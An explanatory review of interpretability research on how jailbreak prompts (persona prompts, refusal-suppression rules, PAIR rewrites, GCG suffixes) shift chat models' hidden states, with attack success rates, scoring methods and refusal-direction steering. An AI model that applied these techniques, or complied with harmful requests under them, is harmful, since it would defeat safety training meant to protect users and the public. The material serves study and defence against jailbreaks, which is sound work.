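# How jailbreak prompts shift a language model's hidden states, and what the shift explains about refusal

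## What are hidden states, refusals and jailbreak prompts?

A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request reworded or extended so that a chat model answers it instead of refusing. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Llama or Qwen to refuse harmful requests, but users have found wordings that get past this training ever since ChatGPT's first release. When a model's weights are public, researchers can run the same request with and without the jailbreak and record the model's hidden states, which are the vectors it computes while producing its answer. They subtract one set of hidden states from the other and use the difference, called the shift, to explain why the model didn't refuse.

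In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) define jailbreaks as changes to a prompt that bring out harmful responses the model previously refused to give. Under this definition, a request that the model already answers in its plain form can't be jailbroken, and they exclude such requests from their steering experiments.

### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, as in the notation of Arditi, Obeso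 and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of the token at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and MLP stands for the feed-forward block. The equations leave out some details, such as normalisation and the encoding of word order. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ uses only that position and earlier ones, so information only flows forwards through the prompt. Many papers call the running sum the residual stream, a notion that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

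Each block only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any layer is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. This makes it reasonable to subtract one hidden state from another, or to ask which block contributed a given part. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

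### The chat template

Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that chat models continue a sequence of tokens like any other language model of this kind. A conversation therefore has to become one long string. The chat template uses fixed tokens to mark the start and end of the user's turn, with the user's text between them, and then the start of the assistant's turn. Each model expects its own format, according to Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs*.

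The research often refers to two positions in this string. The instruction-end position is the last token of the user's own text, and the template-end position is the last token of the template, just before the reply begins. The model computes the probabilities for its first word from the hidden state at the template-end position, and by then attention can carry information there from the whole prompt. The token at that position is the same in every conversation with a given model, so if two prompts produce different hidden states there, the difference must come from the earlier text. Arditi and colleagues concentrate on the closing template tokens for a similar reason, to see how the model formulates its response.

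### Refusal training

After pretraining, a model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful ones, using example replies and preferences between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the preferred and rejected replies, without a second model to predict preferences.

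The training works on plain requests. When Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave 32 harmful prompts to the leading models of spring 2023 without any jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one and Claude v1.3 none. But the training seems to leave the underlying abilities in place. Ball and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of DPO in which training against toxic text taught the model to avoid using its ability to produce such text, but did not remove that ability. Refusals also open with the same predictable phrases, so Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, can usually identify one within a few tokens.

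### What jailbreak prompts look like

Researchers have catalogued dozens of jailbreaks. The ones that matter for hidden-state work fall roughly into these kinds:

- A persona prompt tells the model to play a character who ignores the rules, often with a page of instructions about how the character talks.
- A style instruction leaves the request as it is and constrains the form of the reply, for instance by prescribing how it must open, allowing only short words, demanding a data format, or forbidding the vocabulary of refusals.
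- A persuasion prompt gives the model reasons to help. Another language model often writes it, either in one go or over several rounds in response to the target's replies.
- Fictional framing places the request inside a story, a poem or a hypothetical scenario.
- A machine-optimised suffix is a string of tokens that a search program has chosen and attached to the request. To a person it usually looks like gibberish.

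Other jailbreaks encode the request, translate it, or split it into fragments, and many successful ones combine several tricks. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) also counts "abliteration" as an attack, but it is not a jailbreak prompt because it alters the model's weights rather than the prompt.

How often a jailbreak prompt succeeds depends heavily on the model. In tests by Wei and colleagues, one popular persona prompt got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 to answer none. Claude's developer had apparently trained it against harmful role play, but for every request at least one of the other attacks worked. Ball and colleagues tested a machine-optimised suffix on two open models from 2023, and it succeeded 86% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 13% on MPT 7B.

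### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed the two best-known explanations of why jailbreaks work, before most of the research on hidden states. Both start from how developers train the models.

*Competing objectives* is the idea that a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and that a prompt can bring these objectives into conflict. For example, a prompt can tell the model to begin with a cheerful, willing opening. This instruction looks harmless, and training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions. After such an opening, a refusal would be very unlikely in ordinary text. Wei and colleagues tested whether the wording of the opening mattered. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 harmful prompts with a willing opening and 2 with a neutral greeting instead. It answered 8 when given rules that banned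 the language of refusal, and none when those rules were inverted. These numbers are small, but both comparisons go in the same direction.

*Mismatched generalisation* attributes some jailbreaks to pretraining covering far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to follow instructions in an encoding or a rare language that its safety training didn't include. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in a common text encoding, with 91% of outcomes neither an answer nor a refusal. The more capable GPT-4 understood them and answered 34% of the harmful ones. On this account, a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak in some respects, because it has more abilities that safety training didn't cover.

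Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of the models they tested and called their confirmation indirect. They suggested that later work might examine the effects of safety training inside the model. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood" and cited the same two explanations as a prominent hypothesis. Neither explanation strictly predicts what hidden states will show, but each suggests something about them. If safety training does not cover a prompt, one would expect little sign in the hidden states that the model recognised the harm. The model could recognise the harm and still answer if its objectives compete.

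### How researchers score a refusal

The attack success rate is the fraction of harmful requests tried with a jailbreak that the model answers. Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult.

The cheapest way to detect refusals is to search replies for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 replies at no cost. This method mistakes replies that apologise and then help for refusals, and refusals in unusual words for successful jailbreaks. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a model asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat detergent instead warned parents about the dangers. A check for refusal phrases at the start of the reply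 scored this as a jailbreak. The same check also counts gibberish as a jailbreak, which is a problem because some jailbreaks and some interventions on hidden states make models incoherent.

Most recent studies use a judge model, which is a second language model or a trained classifier that receives the request and the reply and returns a verdict. Davis and colleagues found that the choice of judge can outweigh other factors. For one machine-optimised attack on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the reported success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as judge and 88% with Gemma 4 12B, under the same judging prompt. The attack was rerun with each judge, which also guided it, so the gap is not due to scoring alone. The gap is still unsurprising given the judges' errors on human-labelled replies. The Qwen judge missed about 74% of the replies that fully answered a harmful request, while the Gemma judge counted about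 38% of plain refusals as compliance.

Better judging procedures exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six on the same human-labelled replies, using the same 27-billion-parameter model for every procedure that needed a general judge. The best procedure, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores each, matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies. The same researchers created both the procedure and that dataset, which may have helped its score. On a harder set of 330 replies without outright refusals, over a third of the replies that the weakest evaluator classified as jailbreaks were labelled failures by humans.

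Reading replies by hand is the standard for checking other scoring methods, but researchers usually don't read every reply because doing so is costly and hard to scale, as *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) notes. Hand reading can also change a study's conclusions. Ball and colleagues' judges gave one fragment-splitting jailbreak a success rate of 86% on Qwen1.5 14B, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that the model had often just repeated the question, so they removed that jailbreak from their analysis of the model. Human raters disagree too, though less sharply. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters who could not see which model or condition a reply came from agreed on compliance 89% of the time. The judge model matched their consensus on 92 of 97 replies, and all five of its errors overstated the attack's success.

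A low attack success rate does not imply a high refusal rate. When Wei and colleagues scrambled requests with a letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 answered 16% and refused 22%. They labeled the remaining 62% "unclear" because the model had misunderstood the request or wandered off topic.

### Three meanings of "degree of refusal"

When a paper reports that a model refuses "more" or "less", this may refer to the refusal rate over many prompts, the probability of refusing one particular prompt, or how much help a single reply contains. A model with a 50% refusal rate could always refuse half the prompts and never the rest, or it could refuse every prompt half the time.

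A model can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on another because it usually draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, 20 times each on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge labeled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance, and 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. Much of this variation came from requests for copyrighted text, whose harmfulness is debatable, and some came from noise in the judge's labels. Howard and colleagues used a much higher temperature, 2.0, on seven open models. Among prompts that a model refused when it always took the most likely token, between 14.5% and 38% produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries.

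Sampling is slow, so Arditi and colleagues also use a shortcut. They list the tokens $\mathcal{R}$ with which a given model tends to begin its refusals and add up their probabilities at the template-end position:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

For the Gemma models, $\mathcal{R}$ contains only the token "I". The resulting score separates harmful from harmless requests well on Gemma 2B, but it only measures how likely the reply is to start with "I", and such a reply can still go on to help.

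Partial compliance is a property of the reply. Larsen has a separate class for replies that give limited information with caveats, and other evaluators score replies from 0 to 1. Studies that need a yes-or-no label must count partial compliance as one or the other; Mu counts partial successes as successes. The three meanings do not always apply together, even within one experiment. Of Larsen's four models, Gemma 3 12B had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%, and also the most consistent labels from one run to the next, and 14.4% of its replies gave partial help.

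The difference between the probability of refusal and the outcome of a single run matters especially in hidden-state research, because the model computes its hidden state at the template-end position before it samples the first token of the reply. Twenty runs of one prompt therefore share essentially the same hidden state there, even when some end in refusal and others in an answer.

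## How do researchers measure the shift that a jailbreak prompt causes?

To measure the shift, Ball and colleagues combine 352 harmful requests with 26 types of jailbreak. For example, one combination pairs a question about cutting down a stop sign with an instruction to write an encyclopaedia article on it. They record the model's hidden states for the request with and without the jailbreak, at the instruction-end position in a layer near the middle of the model.

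Let $h(p)$ be the hidden state that the model computes for a prompt $p$ at one fixed layer and position, and let $p'$ be the jailbroken version of $p$. The shift is

$$\Delta(p) = h(p') - h(p)$$

A single shift mixes the general effect of the jailbreak with whatever its wording does to this particular request. Ball and colleagues therefore average the shifts over 282 pairs for each type of jailbreak, which gives the jailbreak vector:

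$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Delta(p_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h(p'_k) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h(p_k)$$

The right-hand side is the average jailbroken state minus the average plain state, so researchers can compute it without knowing which prompts belong together. But pairing the prompts guarantees that both averages cover the same requests. If the jailbroken prompts were about fraud and the plain ones about weapons, the vector would also contain the difference between those topics.

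The average does not show how much the shift varies between requests. If a jailbreak moved half the requests by (−5, 5) and the other half by (−5, −5), its jailbreak vector would be (−5, 0), which matches none of the individual shifts.

### Measuring against an axis

A shift of a few thousand numbers is hard to interpret on its own. Any change to a prompt produces one, even a change of length or format. To find out whether a jailbreak affects something related to refusal, researchers compare its shift with an axis that they have built from other prompts. The usual axis is a difference in means, the average hidden state of a set of harmful prompts minus that of a set of harmless ones:

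$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The length of $d$ is the distance between the two averages. Dividing $d$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{d}$, which keeps only the direction. The projection of a hidden state $h$ on this direction is the dot product $h \cdot \hat{d}$, which measures how far the state lies in that direction. A jailbreak changes the projection by $\Delta \cdot \hat{d}$.

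Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors instead:

$$\cos(h, d) = \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert} = \frac{h \cdot \hat{d}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. It equals the projection divided by the length of the hidden state, so it can fall because the projection shrinks or because the hidden state grows in some other direction.

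Projection also makes it possible to take an axis out of a vector. Ball and colleagues do this to see what is left of a jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component:

$$r = v - (v \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Ablation subtracts the hidden states' component along a direction while the model runs, and steering adds or subtracts a whole vector. These interventions can show that a direction affects the model's replies, whereas comparing recorded hidden states can only show that the two are correlated.

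### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates. The average harmless prompt sits at (0, 0) and the average harmful prompt at (10, 0), so the axis runs along the first coordinate and $\hat{d}$ is (1, 0). A plain harmful request has the hidden state (9, 1), and its jailbroken version has (4, 6). The shift is (4, 6) − (9, 1) = (−5, 5).

The table adds a third hidden state, (9, 13.5), which another prompt might produce.

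| | Plain request (9, 1) | Jailbroken request (4, 6) | Other prompt (9, 13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on the axis | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Length of the hidden state | 9.06 | 7.21 | 16.22 |
| Cosine with the axis | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Distance to the harmful centre | 1.41 | 8.49 | 13.54 |
| Distance to the harmless centre | 9.06 | 7.21 | 16.22 |

The jailbreak lowers the projection from 9 to 4 and the cosine from 0.99 to 0.55. The third state also has a cosine of 0.55, but its projection is still 9. Its cosine is lower only because its second coordinate is large, so a lower cosine does not necessarily mean a weaker signal along the axis.

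Ball and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues both report cosines when they compare prompts with and without a jailbreak. A jailbreak that adds a page of role-play instructions could plausibly lengthen the hidden state in directions unrelated to harm, which would shrink its cosine with the harm direction even if its projection onto that direction stayed the same. The cosine is still informative because most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before each block processes it, so growth in other directions does shrink the harm component that the block receives. Reporting both the projection and the cosine would show whether the harm component itself shrank or the rest of the hidden state grew.

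Researchers can also compute the cosine between the shift and the axis. For the shift (−5, 5), the cosine is −0.71, so half of the shift's squared length comes from its component backwards along the axis and the other half from its component perpendicular to it. Subtracting the component along the axis leaves (0, 5). Researchers cannot tell from the geometry whether this remainder helps the jailbreak succeed or merely reflects its wording.

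### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each hidden state from thousands of coordinates to a few. It finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Researchers usually plot the first two components, with one point for each prompt.

PCA doesn't use labels, so the first component will separate harmful from harmless prompts only if that difference is the largest one in the data. A small but important difference may not appear in a plot of the first two components. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) used PCA on eight open chat models. The first two components covered between 23% and 55% of the variance, depending on the model, so their plots leave out at least 45% of it. They also plotted the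 third to sixth components, where harmful and harmless prompts were not well separated.

The choice of prompts used to fit the components also affects what the map shows. Zheng and colleagues studied safety prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message to make a model more careful. They fitted PCA to requests with and without these instructions, so the map could include a direction that the safety prompts introduced. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, fitted PCA only to plain harmful and harmless prompts, then placed the jailbroken prompts on the finished map. This stops the jailbreaks from influencing the axes, but it discards any part of the shift that lies outside the plane of the map, so a large shift could look small.

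On this map, Lin and colleagues define the acceptance direction as the unit vector from the harmful centre $c_r$ to the harmless centre $c_a$:

$$e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\lVert c_a - c_r \rVert}$$

The acceptance direction is the reverse of the difference in means, except that Lin and colleagues compute it after using PCA to reduce each hidden state to two numbers. They use it to test whether successful jailbreaks move requests towards the harmless ones. In the worked example, the acceptance direction is (−1, 0), and the jailbroken request has moved 5 units along it.

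### Probes and nearest-centre scores

A probe learns its direction from labelled examples. The most common kind is logistic regression, which finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ and turns a hidden state into a probability:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers can train different probes on the same hidden states by changing the labels. Zheng and colleagues reduced the hidden states to four principal components, then trained one probe to predict whether a request was harmful and another to predict how often the model refused it in 20 sampled replies. The second probe's weights give the direction in which refusal becomes more likely.

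A probe discards every part of the hidden state that is perpendicular to its weights. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts the label, but the model may not use this information to generate its reply. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the label. If every harmful example is a command and every harmless one is a question, the probe can score perfectly by recognising commands.

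A nearest-centre score asks which of two groups a hidden state resembles more. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, subtract two cosines:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Zhao and colleagues assign a prompt to the harmful group if its score is positive and to the harmless group if it is negative. They acknowledge that zero, their default threshold, may not be the best one, because the groups probably overlap.

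Their score doesn't work on the worked example because the harmless centre is at (0, 0), and a vector of length zero has no angle. Adding 20 to the second coordinate of every point fixes this and leaves the shift at (−5, 5) and the projections at 9 and 4. The plain request now scores 0.08 and the jailbroken one −0.04, so by this score the jailbreak has moved the request into the harmless group. But the cosine of the plain request with the axis has dropped from 0.99 to 0.39, even though the points have kept their positions relative to each other. Cosines of hidden states depend on where the zero point lies, and in a real model the zero point need not be near either centre.

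A nearest-centre score also ignores how well the prompt fits its assigned group. In the original example, the state (9, 13.5) is more than 13 units from both centres, but it is still classed as harmful because there are only two groups and the harmful centre is closer.

### Which layer and which position?

All these measures require choosing a layer, and researchers choose differently. Zheng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use the top layer. Zheng and colleagues reason that the last input token's hidden state there combines what the model has understood with how it will respond. Arditi and colleagues exclude the last fifth of the layers when they look for a refusal direction. They wanted a direction with a more general effect, and one so close to the output may only control whether the reply starts with a particular word, such as "I".

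To test how much the choice of layer matters, Ball and colleagues subtracted jailbreak vectors from the hidden states of Qwen1.5 14B, a 40-layer model, while it processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. With vectors from layer 4, between 63% and 74% of the jailbreaks still worked, only slightly fewer than the 77% that worked with a random vector. With vectors from layer 15, between 0.4% and 23% still worked. A vector's usefulness can therefore depend heavily on the layer it comes from, even when the procedure and the pairs of prompts are the same.

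The best layer differs between models. Arditi and colleagues tried every combination of layer and closing template token and kept the vector that had the strongest effect on refusal without much changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B both have 80 layers, but the best vector came from layer 21 in Llama and layer 62 in Qwen. It came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier one in the other four.

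A shift measured at the instruction-end position will come partly from differences in the tokens there. A plain request may end in a question mark, while its jailbroken version may end in gibberish or a formatting rule. The template-end position avoids this problem, but the hidden state there may reflect the model's upcoming response more than its interpretation of the request. Zhao and colleagues measure both positions and find that the states group mainly by harmfulness at the instruction end and by refusal at the template end, so a shift at one position can't substitute for a shift at the other.

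### Why the reference prompts have to match

The axis from harmless to harmful contains every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, so ideally the sets differ only in harmfulness. Lin and colleagues likewise say that the first PCA components will mostly capture harmfulness if the sets are alike in other respects, such as length and the form of the question.

Zheng and colleagues created an early matched set of this kind in 2024. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative to deceive people and how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. They dropped a pair if GPT-3.5 Turbo refused its harmless question, checked the rest by hand, and sampled pairs of similar length. This left 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8. Lin and colleagues reused these questions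 for their maps. Ball and colleagues later had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request into a harmless one that kept the opening, the main verb and as many other words as possible.

Arditi and colleagues matched their prompts less closely. Their harmful instructions come from collections of dangerous requests, while their harmless ones come from a general set that includes grammar exercises and a request for a memorial day speech. The difference in means between these sets could therefore include differences in topic and style. To guard against this, they test what happens when they add each vector to the model's hidden states or remove it. These tests show that the chosen vector affects refusal, but not that it represents only refusal, and they say its meaning remains unclear.

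Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of less careful matching. They had used their hidden-state directions to train improved safety prompts, and they repeated the training after replacing the harmful questions with commands from another collection. The models still answered 1.6% of harmful requests on average, but their replies to ordinary instructions got worse, winning 59.0% of comparisons with a reference model instead of 63.5%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the difference between questions and commands interfered.

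Even when the harmful and harmless prompts are perfectly matched, an axis between the two sets may represent harm, refusal or a mixture, because a well-trained model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones. To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues build their centres from refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts, then check which centre these exceptions are closer to.

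### What Zheng and colleagues found

Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations for why safety prompts make models refuse more. The first was that models struggle to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety prompts help them do so. The second was that models already recognise harmful requests but often fail to refuse them, and safety prompts make refusal more likely. The researchers tested three safety prompts on eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each.

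The results supported the second explanation. On the PCA maps, harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably increase the separation. The three safety prompts moved the questions, including the harmless ones, in similar directions, usually partly toward higher refusal probability. With the longest prompt, the share of harmful questions that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 answered at least once in 20 tries fell from 65% to 20%, and the share of harmless questions that Llama 2 refused at least once rose from 4% to 21%.

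Later papers disagree about what this study claimed. Zhao and colleagues list it among the works that assume the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues say it asserts that the two are distinct. The study itself supports the second reading on the main point. It mainly argues that a model can recognise harm without refusing, and it fits separate probes for harmfulness and refusal.

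The training experiment supports the same conclusion. With an existing safety prompt, the eight models answered 10.3% of the harmful requests in a standard collection. Training the prompt on both the refusal and harmfulness probes reduced this to 1.4%. Training it on the harmfulness probe alone reduced it only to 10.0%.

Zheng and colleagues did not show that harmfulness and refusal are independent. They measured both at the same token position and did not test adding each direction separately to the hidden states. Leaving out the harmfulness probe made their results only slightly worse, and they suggest this may be because training on refusal already requires the model to recognise harm. Safety prompts moved the hidden states only partly along their refusal direction, and they judged the separation of the groups largely from two-dimensional maps. Zhao and colleagues tested independence more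 directly in 2025, using separate directions from the two token positions.

### Isolating the jailbreak's effect

A jailbreak makes a prompt longer, changes its style and often adds new topics, all of which move the hidden state. Controls are comparison prompts that share some of these changes but lack the feature that is supposed to make the jailbreak work.

For machine-optimised suffixes, the natural control is a random suffix of equal length. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B in three versions: unchanged, with one optimised suffix, and with a freshly sampled random suffix. The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was lower with the optimised suffix than with the random one, so added gibberish alone doesn't explain the drop, although the test covers only one suffix on one small model. A persona prompt is fluent text, so an innocent role-play instruction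 of similar length would be a better control for it than random tokens.

A harmless rewording keeps most of the request but removes the harm. The difference between the two versions' hidden states shows the effect of the harm itself and gives a scale for measuring the jailbreak's shift. If the jailbreak moves the hidden state in the same direction as the rewording does, the model seems to represent the request as less harmful. One could also put the harmless version inside the jailbreak. If its hidden state moved by the same amount as the harmful request's, much of the shift would come from the jailbreak's wording, regardless of the request.

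An unsuccessful jailbreak helps separate the effects of rewording a prompt from those of defeating refusal. Ball and colleagues used translation into Italian, which got only 0.6% of the requests answered on Qwen1.5 14B, and built a vector from it as they did for successful jailbreaks. They also built a vector for happiness from 203 pairs of happy and sad statements, because hidden states in language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated vectors might look alike. The successful jailbreaks' vectors resembled each other more than they resembled either control vector, but the gap was smaller on MPT 7B. Italian isn't a clean control on that model because it got 22% of the requests answered.

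Closer controls exist for some jailbreaks. On Vicuna 13B, an instruction that banned the language of refusal succeeded 84% of the time, while a near-copy that permitted this language succeeded 5% of the time. The two prompts have almost the same length, format and vocabulary, so subtracting one prompt's hidden state from the other's would cancel most of the unwanted differences. Ball and colleagues used these near-copies when they measured success rates, but not when they compared vectors.

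Lin and colleagues compare failed and successful attempts by the same attack. This holds the method constant but not the requests, some of which may be easier to jailbreak than others. Two of their three attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, so the failed attempts had gone through more rounds of rewriting, which can also create differences between the two groups. The researchers repeated the analysis without early stopping and reached the same conclusion.

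Steering needs its own control, because pushing a hidden state in any direction can disrupt the model. When Ball and colleagues subtracted a random vector of the same length as their jailbreak vectors, between 57% and 71% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked on the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. The random vector stopped the rest, sometimes because the model's answer no longer addressed the question. The effect of a jailbreak vector is therefore the difference from the random-vector success rate rather than from 100%.

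## Do successful jailbreaks move a harmful request towards the harmless ones?

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks succeed by bringing a harmful request's hidden state closer to those of harmless requests. On three Llama models, successful jailbreaks moved the hidden state further in that direction, on average, than failed ones. However, the distance associated with success varied between attacks, and the pattern was weaker on Gemma 7B.

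Lin and colleagues started from the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful commands, and attacked each model with three methods. GCG adds a machine-optimised suffix. AutoDAN evolves a long, readable prompt out of handwritten jailbreaks. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, with up to 20 attempts. An attempt counted as failed if the model refused or answered something other than the request. They then placed the original requests, the failed attempts and the successful ones on their PCA map of 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions.

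The map separates harmful from harmless questions well on Llama 2 7B. Its first component explains 46% of the variance in the hidden states of the 200 questions and its second only 4%, so most of the variation on the map lies along one axis. Of the 50.43% that the two components explain together, 85.57% comes from the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and the rest from differences among the questions within each set. The difference between the averages therefore accounts for about 43% of all the variance in the hidden states. That is a large share for questions of similar length and wording, and it supports reading the axis as harmfulness, or as the refusal that usually goes with it.

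### How far do the prompts move?

For each group of prompts, Lin and colleagues report how far its average lies from the harmful centre and from the harmless centre, measured along the acceptance direction. The two distances add up to the gap between the centres, so they convert easily into a position:

$$\text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{harmful}}}{d_{\text{harmful}} + d_{\text{harmless}}} \times 100\%$$

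A group's position runs from 0% at the harmful centre to 100% at the harmless centre. Successful GCG prompts on Llama 2 7B, for example, lie 45.0 units from the harmful centre and 45.5 from the harmless one, which puts them at 49.7%. The table gives each group's rounded position, with failed attempts before the arrow and successful ones after it. The Vicuna 7B figures come from the paper's appendix.

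| Model | Plain requests | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% → 50% | 17% → 49% | 59% → 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% → 53% | 35% → 51% | 55% → 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% → 48% | 41% → 53%* | 61% → 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% → 52% | 23% → 45% | 57% → 55% |
| Vicuna 7B | 58% | −14%* → 8% | none → 47% | 54% → 50% |

\* a single prompt

In all nine comparisons on the Llama models, the successful prompts are closer to the harmless centre than the failed ones, by about 3 to 36 percentage points. Even the successful prompts are still well short of the harmless centre, mostly around halfway there.

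Some of these averages rest on very few prompts. PAIR succeeded only 6 times out of 100 on each Llama 2 model, and AutoDAN succeeded 11 times on the 7B model and 5 times on the 13B model. GCG gives the most reliable comparison because it succeeded more often, but its results differ sharply between models. On Llama 3 8B, GCG had 60 successes and 40 failures, and the averages for the two groups are only 3 points apart.

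The gap between failed and successful prompts also shrinks when the attacks continue past their first success. Without early stopping, failed GCG prompts on Llama 2 7B average 24% and successful ones 39%, so the difference falls from 30 points to 15. On Llama 2 13B it falls from 36 points to 10. Successful GCG prompts therefore still average higher on both models. AutoDAN had no successes on the Llama models without early stopping, so only GCG can be compared.

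*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) later reported a similar association in models that take both images and text. It measured how far an image moves the hidden state from a refusal state towards a jailbreak state, and related this shift to the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Why is there no common threshold?

Position on the axis does not alone decide whether a model answers, because the Llama 2 7B results rule out a single threshold for success that fits both GCG and PAIR. Failed PAIR prompts average 59% on that model, further along than successful GCG prompts at 50%. On all five models, failed PAIR prompts are on average further along than successful prompts from either GCG or AutoDAN.

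A natural threshold is the midpoint. *JailbreakLens* (2024) uses a classifier that finds the main PCA direction and sets the threshold halfway between the median harmful and median harmless prompts. With a threshold near 50% on Lin and colleagues' map of Llama 2 7B, the average successful GCG prompt would fall almost exactly on the threshold, and the average failed PAIR prompt would count as harmless.

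One likely reason is that a prompt can move towards the harmless centre by becoming harmless. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a suffix changed the meaning of a request about hurting people so much that Llama 2 gave tips on estimating better. They count this as a failed jailbreak, although the hidden state may well have moved a long way. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so it can dilute the harm even more. The published averages don't separate off-topic answers from refusals, so we can't tell how much of PAIR's lead comes from requests becoming harmless.

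Another possibility is that PAIR removes the signs of harm without removing the refusal. *HARC* (2026) separates a harm direction from a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. It finds that PAIR prompts suppress the harm direction but still activate the refusal direction. Lin and colleagues' map would combine these two directions. Different attacks may also depend on different features of the hidden state. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes worked well on attacks like those in their training data but transferred to other attacks only within the same family.

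Position still seems to matter. When Lin and colleagues aimed GCG along the acceptance direction, its success rate on Llama 2 13B rose from 26.15% to 62.31%, although the same change did not improve AutoDAN's on that model. This is better evidence than the map alone, because the researchers deliberately changed the movement and observed the replies. But many of the prompts moved far and still failed. On Llama 2 7B, failed prompts from the modified GCG moved 64% of the way on average, compared with 50% for successful prompts from ordinary GCG.

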